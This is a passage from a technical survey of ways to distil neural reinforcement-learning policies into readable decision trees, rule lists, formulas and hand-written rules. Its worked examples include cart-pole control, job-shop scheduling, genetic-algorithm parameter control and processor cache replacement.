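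A tree doesn't have to reproduce the whole staircase, though. A teacher usually switches between two actions where they are about equally good, so the action gaps near the boundary tend to be small. Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2025), in *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis*, give an example with a robot in a slippery maze. The best policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps, only 4% more. It chooses poor actions inside a staircase-shaped corner, but the robot rarely goes there because the tree steers it away.

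### Tests that combine inputs

Diagonal boundaries become easy if each test can compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a constant. Trees with such tests are called oblique. A single test is sometimes enough, as in a program that Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, found for balancing a pole on a cart:

if −0.16 − 0.31x − 2.1v − 6.6θ − 2.3ω > 0, push left; otherwise push right

Here x and v are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and ω are the pole's angle and angular velocity. This one-line rule gets the maximum score of 500.

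Oblique tests are much harder to find than single-input tests. For 100 states with five inputs, there are at most 500 different single-input tests but up to 2.4 billion oblique ones, and finding the best is again NP-hard. Murthy and colleagues therefore start from the best single-input test, adjust the weights one at a time, and make random jumps when the search gets stuck. They also warn that an oblique tree with fewer leaves can contain more information in total, because each test is more complex. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) points out that people find it hard to reason about a test on many inputs. If a test uses only two, they can at least draw its boundary.

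*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) restricts the tests even further, to single inputs and the difference between two inputs, such as the player's position minus the ball's. Its method, INTERPRETER, computes all these differences beforehand and adds them to the data as extra inputs, so the ordinary greedy procedure can find oblique splits. The states come from DAgger or its weighted version, Q-DAgger, in ten rounds of 10,000 steps. INTERPRETER keeps the tree that performs best, converts it into Python if-else statements and merges redundant branches. Extraction takes a few minutes on one ordinary processor, mostly spent running episodes.

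Programs with as few as 16 nodes outperformed the neural teachers on classic control tasks and three Atari games. With 64 nodes, they matched or beat the teachers on six of eight Atari games and matched them on two simulated robots, a running half-cheetah and a swimmer. They failed on Tennis and on two robots that have to keep their balance, a walker and a hopper. When Kohler and colleagues allowed tests only on single inputs, not on differences between inputs, no tree of any size came close to the teachers on Atari.

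The weighting of states mattered less. On the original Atari Pong, DAgger and Q-DAgger produced trees that played about equally well at the same size, whereas in the earlier VIPER experiments, weighting made the Pong trees much smaller. Kohler and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference, including the oblique tests and teachers without a well-estimated Q function. If the tests are the reason, a suitable rule class can partly replace careful weighting.

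### The inputs decide whether a short rule exists

In the Atari result, the trees became short once their inputs included differences between object coordinates, while the boundaries in the teacher's policy stayed the same. VIPER's single-input trees had also played Pong perfectly, but they used seven prepared numbers rather than a raw list of object coordinates.

A rule can't use information missing from its inputs, however long it is. INTERPRETER's inputs are lists of objects on the screen. In the submarine game Seaquest, a rule for when to surface for air can't work if the list omits the oxygen gauge, and Ms. Pac-Man's maze is hard to navigate if the walls are treated as background rather than listed as objects.

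Too many inputs can also make the fitting run out of memory. This happened with games the size of Seaquest, which has 172 inputs and so 14,706 pairs to subtract. Kohler and colleagues solved this by dropping inputs that never change, which left 54 inputs and 1,431 pairs.

Badly chosen inputs can make a simple policy look strange. Kohler and colleagues also applied INTERPRETER to a human expert's fertiliser plan for maize, which gives 27 units on day 39 after planting, 35 on day 45 and 54 on day 80. The extracted program always gave the same amount as the expert, but it uses five tests, one of which subtracts the number of days since planting from a quantity of nitrogen and checks whether the result is below −17.5. Few readers would recognise a three-date schedule in this program.

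### Rule lists and nearly equal actions

A rule list is a series of if-then rules read from the top, where the first rule that applies decides the action. CN2, a standard program for fitting such lists, finds one rule at a time. It builds up the conditions step by step, keeping the most promising candidates, and scores a candidate by

coverage × (accuracy on covered states − share of its action overall)

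where coverage is the fraction of states to which the rule applies. A rule that covers half the states and is right in 90% of them, when its action is right in 60% of all states, scores 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The score favours rules that are both general and accurate.

In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) noticed that ordinary fitting adds unnecessary rules to distinguish between equally good actions. In their example, an agent walks to the top right corner of a 20 × 20 grid with a patch of mud near the centre. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good. The ordinary version of CN2, a rule-learning algorithm, needs one correct action per state, so they had to pick one of the two at random. No short rule can predict random picks, so CN2 divided the grid into several needless regions.

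Their set-valued version records all the good actions for each state and counts a rule as correct if it chooses any of them. An action is good if the teacher gives it at least 90% of the probability of its most probable action. If that action has probability 0.40, for example, any action with at least 0.36 also counts. Two rules then cover the grid by sending the agent right until the last column and then up. These rules lead the agent through the mud, so a refinement step adds exceptions around it, which brings the list to seven rules and restores optimal behaviour.

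Using probabilities in place of action gaps worked here because the learning algorithm behind the Mario teacher gives similar probabilities to actions of similar quality, which not every algorithm does. Coppens and colleagues suggest that the 90% threshold could also apply directly to Q values, but it fails when these are negative, as they are in the grid. If the best action has a value of −10, the threshold is −9, so even the best action falls below it. A fixed limit on the action gap would avoid this problem.

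They then tried the method on a level of a Super Mario game in which the agent collects red coins and avoids green and blue ones. The teacher was a neural network with 2,400 inputs, which describe a 10 × 10 area around Mario. From 50 recorded episodes, the method produced ten rules, such as moving right when there is a red coin ahead and a brick in a certain position. Seven of the ten rules make Mario jump. Jumping is most often the best action, but Mario also has to move right to finish the level, so the returns were poor.

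The refinement step runs the teacher again, collects the states where each rule disagrees with it, and refits that rule with these states added. Over 50 episodes, the refined rules earned about as much as the teacher. They are less readable, and one has seven conditions. The step also collects disagreements only along the teacher's path and doesn't weight them by their action gaps, so it lacks DAgger's protection against compounding errors.

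Decision trees can also be smaller when the method is free to choose among equally good actions. Andriushchenko and colleagues found problems in which some optimal policy fits in a tree of depth 2, but the optimal policy returned by a standard solver doesn't fit even in depth 5. A method that copied the solver's policy exactly would therefore have missed the smaller tree.

### Formulas

Symbolic regression fits a formula by searching through combinations of inputs, constants and arithmetic operations. It keeps the best-fitting formula at each level of complexity, and someone then has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler one. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) takes the simplest formula whose error on validation data is within 10% of the lowest. *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations* (2026) considers formulas with errors of up to 1.5 times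 the lowest and takes the one its regression software scores highest.

The hedging teacher decides how many shares to hold to offset the risk of an option. The textbook answer is the Black–Scholes formula, so the symbolic regression fits only a correction to it:

holding = Black–Scholes holding + g(m, τ, σ), limited to between 0 and 1

Here m compares the share's forward price with the option's exercise price, τ is the time left and σ is the volatility implied by market prices. The formula can be shorter because it doesn't have to repeat what Black–Scholes already contains. The extracted formulas often preserved the network's performance relative to Black–Scholes and improved it on some measures, but not all.

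In the other study, agents learn to order the terms of polynomials so that a standard algebra computation runs faster. An agent gives each of three variables a weight, and the regression fits one equation per weight. The computation depends only on the ordering that the weights produce, so a large error in a weight is harmless if the ordering stays the same, but a tiny error that changes the ordering can slow the computation. Minimising numerical error therefore has the same weakness as counting disagreements. The equations were also fitted only to problems on which the agents had beaten the standard ordering, so they describe successful choices and may work less well on other problems.

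### A heuristic for a simulated bakery

In *Simulation-based generation of heuristics for decision-making in stochastic environments*, Körner, Pasterk and colleagues (2025) extracted the kind of rule a production planner might write. In their simulated bakery, three products share machines, customers arrive in waves, and every few minutes the policy decides which product to start, if any. They trained a deep Q-network in the simulation and extracted a tree with a variant of VIPER that uses the weights directly when growing the tree instead of resampling. They then merged branches that made little difference.

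They used the same method for three versions of the shop.

| Version | Size of extracted tree | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Five-hour day | Depth 11, 62 actions | 45.74 |
| Fourteen-hour day, perishable goods | Depth 11, 48 conditions | 80.05 |
| Same, with most demand for the dearest product | 3 conditions | 138.04 |

The trees performed about as well as the network. Over 1,000 simulated days, they also beat hand-made rules that start production when stock falls below a tuned threshold and build up extra stock before busy periods. Those rules were a rather weak baseline because they didn't rank products by profit, even though the most expensive product sells for four times as much as the cheapest and costs only twice as much to make. Körner and colleagues mention ranking by profit as a possible improvement but didn't test it.

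The last two versions of the shop differ only in customer demand for each product, yet one tree has 48 conditions, which few bakers would call a rule of thumb, and the other has three. The same method produced both trees, so a long tree may simply mean that the problem has no short solution in that class.

### Searching for a program without a teacher

Training a large network first may be wasteful if the final rule has to be small. *SPOT* (2025) argues that a small tree will struggle to imitate a policy too complex for it, and that optimising the tree's own return can work better. The row of nineteen positions is an example, since the closer copy of the teacher earned nothing there.

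Hu, Zhang and Baier (*Scheduling That Speaks*, 2026) train programs directly for job-shop scheduling. Each job is a fixed sequence of operations on different machines, and the aim is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. The program picks one of five familiar dispatching rules, such as "shortest processing time first", and that rule determines the next operation. To pick the rule, the program uses linear tests on five summary numbers, such as the share of machines that are free. One of the programs has two tests, twelve constants and three possible outcomes.

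The method, ProRL, searches at two levels. The outer level changes the program's shape, either by replacing what follows a random point with randomly generated code or by swapping one dispatching rule for another. The inner level keeps the shape fixed and tunes the constants by Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how the return depends on the constants and uses it to choose which values to try next. The best program, old or new, becomes the starting point for the next round.

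The table gives the average excess over the best known finishing time on one set of standard problems.

| Jobs × machines | Best dispatching rule | Neural network choosing among the rules | ProRL, 100 episodes | ProRL, 10,000 episodes | Exact solver, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 9.1% | 0.02% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.4% | 20.8% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 3.9% |

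The network chose from the same five dispatching rules and trained for 10,000 episodes, but it hardly improved on the best single rule. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which comes only at the end of an episode and so gives the network little information about which decisions were good. ProRL needs only the final result. Neural schedulers that build or improve whole schedules are stronger, and the best of them reached 6.5% on the smallest problems in the table and 1.7% on the largest.

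This network would have been a poor one to copy, because even a perfect copy would be about 17% over the best known time on the smallest problems. The study has no extracted rules to compare with, so it doesn't show how a program copied from one of the stronger schedulers would do. Hu and colleagues also trained a new program for each problem, so the results show how well a program can do on a known set of jobs, but not whether it would work for tomorrow's. A factory could repeat the search each day, which would take an average of about 22 minutes for 10,000 episodes or under a minute for 100.

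### Hardening a soft program

Searching through random changes to a program ignores much of the information in each episode. DiPRL instead replaces the program's fixed choices with probabilities, so that ordinary reinforcement learning can adjust it gradually. Each test gives both branches a probability that depends on how clearly the condition holds. At each point, the program also has some probability of ending in an action and some of continuing with another test, so the policy is a weighted mixture of programs of different lengths.

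At the end, someone has to choose one program from the mixture. An earlier method, π-PRL, did this in one step after training by keeping the most probable shape. Hu and colleagues show that the return lost is

m × (value of deleted branches − value of kept branches) / (1 − γ)

averaged over the states the final program visits, where m is the probability of the deleted branches. With γ = 0.99, deleting 10% of the probability loses 10 units if the deleted branches were worth one unit more. In a maze task with a simulated four-legged robot, π-PRL's score dropped from 363 to −506 at this step, and further training only brought it back to −224.

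DiPRL adds a penalty on the entropy of the mixture, which measures how widely the probability is spread over shapes. The deleted probability m can't exceed this entropy, so if training brings the entropy down to 0.01, at most 1% of the probability is left to delete. The penalty's strength adjusts automatically. If it is too strong early on, the program settles on a poor shape, and if it stays too weak, useful behaviour remains spread over branches that will be deleted.

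Hu and colleagues compared DiPRL with trees that VIPER extracted from a neural teacher, limiting both to depth 6. The scores are averages over three runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Neural teacher | Extracted tree | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −62.6 | −67.8 | −79.9 |
| Car in a valley | −98.6 | −97.1 | −110.8 |
| Finding a key and opening a door | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
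| Moon landing | 283.1 | 164.3 | 260.2 |
| Half-cheetah with hurdles | −780 | −1,107 | 724 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | −657 | −997 | 220 |

Extraction did better on the arm and the car, and direct training did better on the last four tasks. On the hurdles and the maze, extraction did worse because the teacher had failed. The key and moon-landing tasks are better evidence against extraction, since the teacher was good and the tree lost much of the teacher's performance. But DiPRL's programs can use linear tests on all the inputs, while VIPER's standard trees test one input at a time, so part of the difference may come from the rule class rather than the use of a teacher. Extracting a tree with linear tests would separate the two explanations.

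Direct training can also fail badly when the search gets stuck. DTSemNets, another method in the same comparison, trains an oblique tree directly. It scored 258 on the moon landing, but it never opened the door and got almost the lowest possible score with the car. A teacher is most useful in such cases because it provides a correct action for every state when the reward alone gives the search too little information.

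Extraction can also supply a starting point for direct optimisation. Andriushchenko and colleagues search for the best tree of a given depth when all the transition probabilities are known. Their program, dtPAYNT, takes a group of candidate trees, loosens the restrictions that the trees place on the policy, and computes the best policy that the looser restrictions allow. If this policy is no better than the best tree found so far, the program discards the whole group. Otherwise it checks whether a small enough tree can express the policy, and divides the group if none can. In a model with 1.5 million states, dtPAYNT started from a tree of 236 tests that another program had copied from an optimal policy. It reduced the tree to 22 tests and lost less than 1% in performance.

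## Reading a rule off the teacher by hand

A person extracting a rule by inspection can look for a pattern first and then choose a form of rule that suits it. This works best when the teacher has few inputs and controls, because a person can compare only a limited number of plots.

Nguyen and colleagues, whose formulas steer a search algorithm, followed a sequence that would suit many other problems:

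1. Find out which inputs and controls affect the return.
2. Plot the teacher's actions against the state.
3. Describe the pattern in words.
4. Write it as a rule.
5. Remove parts of the rule and measure how much return each removal loses.
6. Let a tuning program adjust the constants.

The first four steps produce a guess about what makes the teacher good. The last two test and improve that guess by running the rule, so misreading the teacher does limited harm as long as someone carries out both of those steps.

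### A search algorithm with four parameters

The search algorithm works on a puzzle called OneMax, in which it must find a hidden string of n zeros and ones. It proposes strings, is told how many bits of each are correct, and should reach the hidden string in as few proposals as possible. Nobody needs to solve OneMax in practice, but theorists have studied it closely, so there are strong rules to compare with.

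The algorithm, called the (1+(λ,λ)) genetic algorithm, keeps one current string and repeats two phases. In the mutation phase, it makes several copies of the current string, flips the same number of randomly chosen bits in each, and keeps the best copy. Late in the search, most flips make the string worse, so even the best copy is usually worse than the current string. The crossover phase repairs this copy by making mixtures that take most of their bits from the current string and a few from the copy. The best result replaces the current string if it is at least as good.

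Four parameters control this process:

- λm is the number of mutated copies.
- α sets the strength of mutation, with about α × λm flipped bits in each copy.
- λc is the number of mixtures.
- β sets how much the mixtures take from the mutated copy, with each bit coming from it with probability β/λc.

Suppose 990 of 1,000 bits are correct, and the algorithm makes ten copies with ten flipped bits each. Each flip has a 1% chance of correcting a wrong bit, so there is a 63% chance that at least one copy contains a useful flip. That copy probably also contains nine harmful flips, so it scores 982. A mixture that takes the useful flip and none of the harmful ones scores 991, one more than the original.

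Theorists had already found a good rule for this algorithm. It sets both λm and λc to √(n/(n − f)), where f is the number of correct bits, and keeps α and β at 1. This gives √(1,000/10) = 10 in the example and 1.4 at the start of a search, when half the bits are correct. Under this rule the number of proposals grows in proportion to n, which theorists have proved impossible with fixed parameters. Researchers in this field therefore usually score a method by its average number of proposals divided by n, where lower is better.

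### Training a teacher worth reading

The teacher was a double deep Q-network, a version of deep Q-learning that is less likely to overestimate the value of actions. Its only input was f, and it chose each of the four parameters from seven values. Nguyen and colleagues trained a separate network for each problem size, which took 30 to 60 minutes on one processor core. They ran each training five times and kept the best network.

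The standard setup learned poorly, so the researchers made three changes. They gave the network a separate set of outputs for each parameter, instead of one output for each of the 2,401 combinations. They shifted the reward to encourage exploration. They also raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9998, because these searches are long and, at 0.99, a reward 500 steps ahead counts for less than 1% of its value. At size 500, the three changes together improved the score from 5.96 to 4.81.

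Nguyen and colleagues also tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular method that adjusts action probabilities in small steps. The best PPO policies used one copy, one mixture and the lowest available mutation strength in every state. Only β varied, and it varied randomly. Plots of these policies show flat lines and noise, so a reader can't learn from them when to change a parameter. The team tried several standard remedies, including automatic tuning of seven training settings, but none worked.

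The PPO policy's scores on small puzzles would not have revealed the problem. At size 100 it scored 4.9, well ahead of the theory rule's 5.8 (lower is better). But with these settings the algorithm does little more than flip one random bit at a time and keep the change if it doesn't make the result worse. When k bits are wrong, correcting one takes n/k proposals on average, and these waits add up to a score that grows with the logarithm of n. At size 2,000 PPO scored 8.3 and the theory rule 6.7. Anyone planning to read a rule off a teacher should therefore check its actions as well as its score, preferably on more than one problem size.

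### Which parameters matter

To find out which parameters were worth reading, Nguyen and colleagues trained new networks that controlled some of them, while the theory rule set the rest. They started with λm, tried adding each of the others, kept the best pair, and continued until the network controlled all four. The table shows the networks' scores, averaged over sizes 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000.

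| Parameters under the network's control | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (theory rule) | 6.60 |
| λm | 6.29 |
| λm and α | 5.20 |
| λm, α and λc | 5.03 |
| All four | 5.09 |

They concluded that λm matters most, followed by α, λc and finally β. The evidence for β coming last is good, since adding it to λm alone made the average slightly worse. The rest of the order is less certain. Every network controlled λm, so the experiment never compared it with the other parameters on equal terms. Controlling λm and λc gave an average of 5.49, which was not significantly different from the result for λm and α.

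Training noise also affects this kind of comparison. At size 1,000, a network that controlled all four parameters scored 5.40, worse than the 4.87 scored by one that controlled only three. The three-parameter network had β fixed at 1. The four-parameter network could have kept β at 1.125, the closest value available to it, so it probably learned less well. Retraining a teacher with fewer controls measures both how useful the controls are and how hard they are to learn, and the two are difficult to separate.

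### From curves to formulas

Because f is the teacher's only input, four plots, one for each parameter, show its whole policy. Nguyen and colleagues plotted each parameter against the fraction of correct bits, so that networks for six problem sizes could share a plot. Symbolic regression could have searched for the formulas automatically, but with a single input the curves were simple enough to read by eye.

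The networks kept λm at 1 for most of the search. At about 95% correct bits it began to rise, to values close to those of the theory rule. The mutation strength α jumped to a high value at about the same point. The number of mixtures λc was roughly twice what theory recommends, and β showed no clear trend. The resulting rule is short:

```
if f/n <= 0.95:   λm = 1              α = 0.001
otherwise:        λm = √(n/(n − f))   α = 1
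always:           λc = 2√(n/(n − f))  β = 1
```

The rule only approximates the networks' behaviour. Its value of 0.001 is far below 0.25, the lowest mutation strength the networks could choose. For some problem sizes, the networks' α started high, dropped, and rose again near the end. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of the rule with this U shape, found that it performed slightly worse, and left the U shape out. A fitting algorithm designed to match the networks as closely as possible would have favoured keeping it.

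### Why the rule works

In the first part of the search, the rule makes one copy with a mutation strength of 0.001. The algorithm always flips at least one bit, and at this strength it flips two or more only about once in 2,000 attempts. Otherwise, the current string and its copy differ in a single bit, so every mixture of the two is identical to one of them. The algorithm doesn't evaluate these duplicates, so the crossover phase uses no proposals and the value of λc makes no difference. Up to 95%, the rule therefore amounts to flipping one random bit at a time.

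This is almost what the collapsed PPO policy did throughout the search. It works well while many bits are wrong but is slow for the last few. Starting with half the bits correct, it needs about 2.3n proposals to reach 95%, a little under half of the hand-written rule's total. With n = 40,000, flipping single bits to the end would take about 10.5n proposals in all, compared with 5.0n for the hand-written rule. PPO learned settings that suit the easy part of the search and used them throughout, whereas the Q-networks also learned when to change them.

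The doubled λc matters only after the switch. In the earlier example, with 990 of 1,000 bits correct, suppose the best copy has one useful flip and nine harmful ones. With ten mixtures, each bit comes from the copy with probability 1/10, and the chance that at least one mixture takes the useful flip and none of the harmful ones is 33%. With 20 mixtures, each takes fewer bits from the copy, and the chance rises to 47%. The extra mixtures use few proposals because many are duplicates of the current string. The table gives approximate figures for the whole iteration, including the ten mutated copies and the iterations in which no copy has a useful flip.

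| Mixtures | Chance of isolating the useful flip | Proposals per iteration | Proposals per improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (theory) | 33% | 16.5 | 80 |
| 20 (hand-written rule) | 47% | 18.0 | 60 |
| 49 | 57% | 19.1 | 53 |

Flipping one bit at a time would take 100 proposals per improvement at this stage. The benefit of a large λc depends on skipping duplicates. With 49 mixtures, evaluating every one would use 59 proposals per iteration, and the advantage would disappear.

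### Taking the rule apart

Next, Nguyen and colleagues replaced parts of the rule with the corresponding parts of the theory rule. These are the scores at size 40,000.

| Parts of the hand-written rule in use | Score |
|---|---|
| None (theory rule) | 6.88 |
| λm switch | 6.60 |
| α switch | 6.16 |
| Doubled λc | 6.08 |
| λm switch and doubled λc | 6.17 |
| α switch and doubled λc | 5.36 |
| All three | 5.01 |

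The order of importance differs from the one for the networks. λm is supposedly the most important parameter, but its switch has the smallest effect when used alone. Adding it to the doubled λc makes the score slightly worse, but once the α switch is also used, adding it improves the score from 5.36 to 5.01. This makes sense because the rule makes only one copy early on. That is efficient if the copy has a single flipped bit, but with α at 1 it often has several, and there are no other copies to choose from.

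Testing each part by itself would therefore have been misleading. Adding the λm switch to the doubled λc made the score worse, so someone who tested it that way might have discarded the switch and missed a worthwhile improvement. Removing one part at a time from the complete rule is safer. Nguyen and colleagues did this for the two switches but not for the doubled λc, so there is no score for both switches with the theory's λc.

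### Retuning the constants

The numbers in a rule written by eye are rough. A person can see that λc is about twice the theoretical value, but not whether 1.8 or 2.5 would work better. The teacher's own value may not be the best one for the rule, because the rule is simpler and behaves differently elsewhere. Once the form of the rule is fixed, only a few constants are left to choose, and a program can choose them by running the rule many times, without using the teacher.

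Nguyen and colleagues turned four constants into adjustable parameters and gave them to SMAC3, a program that tunes the settings of other algorithms. It tried each candidate set of values in 100 runs and repeated the promising ones 1,000 times. The total budget was one million runs on problems of size 200 to 2,000.

| Constant | By hand | Tuned | Range searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching point for λm | 0.95 | 0.9596 | 0.5 to 1 |
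| Switching point for α | 0.95 | 0.9590 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Early value of α | 0.001 | 0.00104 | 0.001 to 0.1 |
| Factor in λc | 2 | 4.89 | 1 to 5 |

Three of the constants hardly changed. The two switching points stayed almost equal, so one shared switch is probably enough. The early value of α has little influence because even at 0.1, the top of its range, the algorithm flips a single bit about 95% of the time. Only the factor in λc changed much, from 2 to 4.89.

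That value is close to the upper limit of 5, so the best factor may be higher. Raising the limit would probably help only a little, though. In the example with 990 correct bits, going from 49 mixtures to 100 would only lower the proposals per improvement from about 53 to 51.

The larger factor would have been hard to read off the networks, because they could choose λc only from powers of two from 1 to 64 and were imperfect. Inspecting the networks gave the form of the rule and a rough starting value for its constant. That value was too low, and tuning corrected it.

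### How the rule compares with its teacher

The hand-written rule first appeared in *Multi-parameter Control for the (1+(λ,λ))-GA on OneMax via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Doerr and Le, 2025), where it beat the theory rule by 27% and the best earlier policy by 13%. That earlier policy also came from automatic tuning, but it keeps α and β constant and ties λc to λm by a fixed ratio. The 2026 paper added the tuned version. Scores stay nearly constant as problems grow to size 40,000, which is 20 times the largest size on which Nguyen and colleagues trained a network or tuned the constants. They are about 6.9 for the theory rule, 5.8 for the earlier policy, 5.0 for the hand-written rule and 4.7 for the tuned one.

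The published tables give the networks' scores only up to size 2,000 and the hand-written rule's only from size 3,000.

| Problem size | Theory rule | Earlier policy | Network | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.59 | 5.59 | 5.40 | |
| 1,500 | 6.65 | 5.62 | 4.97 | |
| 2,000 | 6.68 | 5.67 | 5.16 | |
| 3,000 | 6.72 | | | 4.83 |
| 10,000 | 6.83 | | | 4.93 |
| 40,000 | 6.88 | | | 5.01 |

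With the theory rule as the baseline, the network gains 1.52 at size 2,000 and the hand-written rule gains 1.90 at size 3,000. The value retained is therefore about 125%, if the small difference in size doesn't matter. The hand-written rule had some advantages over the network. It could use a much lower mutation strength, it avoided the random variation between training runs, and it could draw on what six networks had in common.

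OneMax is close to ideal for inspection because the state is a single number and the best behaviour changes only once. Nguyen and colleagues also already had a good rule from theory, √(n/(n − f)), so they only had to notice in the plots where the networks matched it and where they didn't.

### Glider and the order of instructions

When a policy has many inputs, nobody can plot all of it, so inspection has to begin by finding out what information the teacher uses. A well-known example comes from processor cache design.

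A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. When it is full, the processor has to remove something to make room. The usual baseline, called LRU, removes whatever has gone unused for longest. The best possible choice, called Belady's algorithm, is to remove the data whose next use is furthest in the future. A processor can't run it because it requires knowledge of the future, but a researcher can apply it afterwards to a recording of a program's memory accesses.

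Shi, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Applying Deep Learning to the Cache Replacement Problem*, used such recordings to train a neural network to predict, for every access, whether Belady's algorithm would have kept the data. Their teacher learned by imitating an optimal offline policy rather than by trial and error. It was a recurrent network, which reads a sequence in order, with an attention layer, which weights each earlier item by its relevance to the current prediction. Its input was the history of load instructions, which fetch data from memory.

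On recordings of six programs, the network was right 82.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% for Hawkeye, the best existing predictor, which looks only at the current instruction. But the network was far too large and slow to use in a cache. Such networks take milliseconds to make a prediction, and a cache needs one within nanoseconds.

To learn what the network needed, Shi and colleagues varied the length of the history and found that accuracy improved up to about 30 past instructions. At first the attention weights didn't show which of these instructions mattered, because they were spread almost evenly over the history. Shi and colleagues then increased a scaling factor to force the network to concentrate its attention. On one program, a few past instructions then had most of the weight, and accuracy fell only from 85.2% to 85.0%.

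This suggested that the network's predictions depended on whether certain instructions had occurred recently, but not on their order. They tested this by shuffling the history before each prediction, and accuracy hardly fell. This is stronger evidence than the attention weights, because the test changed the input and measured the effect, while the concentration of the weights was partly a product of the scaling.

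One of the programs, a network simulator, shows why the order can be unimportant. Several of its functions call a function that schedules messages. The data that the scheduling function loads is worth keeping when one particular function calls it, but usually not otherwise. For four of its load instructions, Hawkeye was right between 53% and 75% of the time, and the neural network at least 90%. For all four, the network gave the most attention to the same earlier instruction, which belonged to that particular calling function. The presence of that instruction in the history is enough to identify the caller.

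The simple predictor, Glider, uses this finding. It stores the last five different load instructions, but not their order. Each load instruction has its own list of 16 integer weights, and each of the five stored instructions selects one weight from the current instruction's list. Glider adds up the five selected weights. The data enters the cache with high priority if the sum is at least 60, low priority if it is negative, and medium priority otherwise. For a sample of accesses, Glider later computes whether Belady's algorithm would have kept the data, and raises the selected weights by one if so or lowers them by one if not.

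This linear predictor, trained on the same recordings as the network, was right 81.2% of the time, so it kept 87% of the network's gain over Hawkeye. The paper lists about 5,000 kilobytes of storage and about 120 operations per prediction for the network, compared with 62 kilobytes and eight operations for Glider. The linear predictor also learned well from a single pass through the data, while the network needed 10 to 15.

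Shi and colleagues extracted the form of the input from the network, not a finished rule. The processor learns Glider's weights afresh for each program and keeps adjusting them as the program runs. This suits caches because the useful instructions differ from program to program, while their order seems to be unimportant across programs.

Glider's gain in speed was smaller than its gain in accuracy. On 33 programs, it ran 8.1% faster than LRU, compared with 5.9% for Hawkeye and 7.6% for the best of the other policies tested. Many wrong predictions lose little time, so accuracy overstates the difference between policies, as fidelity can.

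### RLR and the cost of an input

Some later cache designs instead predict how soon the program will need each piece of data again, which is more informative than predicting whether to keep it. Learned policies in general have remained hard to deploy. Glider's dependence on the address of the current instruction has also drawn an objection. Sethumurugan, Yin and Sartori (2021) set out to do without that address in *Designing a Cost-Effective Cache Replacement Policy using Machine Learning*.

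According to the RLR paper, as quoted in the reading notes *RLR (HPCA 21) 论文阅读*, policies that use the address perform better on almost all test programs than those that don't, but the large last-level cache doesn't normally receive it. Sending it there requires wider data paths and more storage throughout the processor, followed by a great deal of checking, so even a rule that is simple to calculate can be hard to implement if it needs the address. The 62 kilobytes listed for Glider don't include any of this extra hardware or checking.

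Sethumurugan and colleagues trained a deep Q-network with a reward that favours the choices of Belady's algorithm, and gave it only information that the cache already has or can easily collect. Maheshwari and Jangale (2022), in *Cache Replacement Involving Traditional and RL Techniques*, describe the rule that came out of it, called RLR. It calculates a priority for each block of data from three features that stood out when the researchers analysed the network:

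- how long the block went unused between its last two uses,
- the type of the last access to it,
- the number of times the program has used it since it entered the cache.

The first has a weight of 8 and the others a weight of 1. RLR breaks ties between blocks with equal priority by how recently the program used them. It improved performance over LRU by 3.25% on one processor core and 4.86% on four. It needs 16.75 kilobytes for a two-megabyte cache.

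When Maheshwari and Jangale tried to reproduce RLR as a student project, their version ran about 4% slower than LRU. They criticise RLR's fixed weights. Unlike Glider, RLR can't correct its weights while it runs, so they can't adapt when a program's behaviour changes. A mistake in their version could also explain the slowdown, so the result is weak evidence about RLR itself. It does show that a list of important features and three weights may not be enough to rebuild a rule successfully.

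### Keeping half of a teacher

Inspecting a teacher can also reveal that part of it isn't worth copying. *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters* (2018) introduced Decima, a neural scheduler for clusters of computers that process large datasets. A job consists of stages, some of which have to wait for others to finish. Decima repeatedly decides which stage to run next and how many workers to give it.

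Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, chose ten features by hand from older scheduling rules, such as the remaining work in a job and the length of the longest chain of stages still to come. They then fitted a decision tree that compares two stages and predicts which one Decima would rank higher. To schedule the cluster, the tree compares the waiting stages in pairs, and the stage that wins the most comparisons runs next. Comparing pairs keeps the tree's task the same however many stages are waiting. In a test set, the tree picked the stage Decima ranked highest in 91.8% of decisions.

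Hu and colleagues divided the workers equally among the jobs, as an ordinary fair scheduler does, rather than copying Decima's choice of how many workers each job gets. The table gives the average time to complete a job in simulations with batches of 20 jobs.

| Scheduler | Average completion time |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | 363.1 s |
| Fair scheduler | 263.7 s |
| Decima | 198.9 s |
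| Tree with equal division of workers | 191.9 s |

With the fair scheduler as the baseline, the tree retains about 111% of the value. Its advantage over Decima is small compared with the variation between batches (a standard deviation of about 45 seconds), and it comes from dividing workers equally. When Hu and colleagues let the tree use Decima's method for allocating workers instead, completion times rose significantly. They suspect that learning both decisions at once made Decima's search too difficult. The fifth step of the procedure, removing one part at a time, also works on a teacher if its decisions come in separable parts.

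The tree can have up to 1,000 leaves, so it is not a short rule. Hu and colleagues made sense of it by looking at the paths that decisions follow most often, and found that a few paths account for a large share of the decisions.

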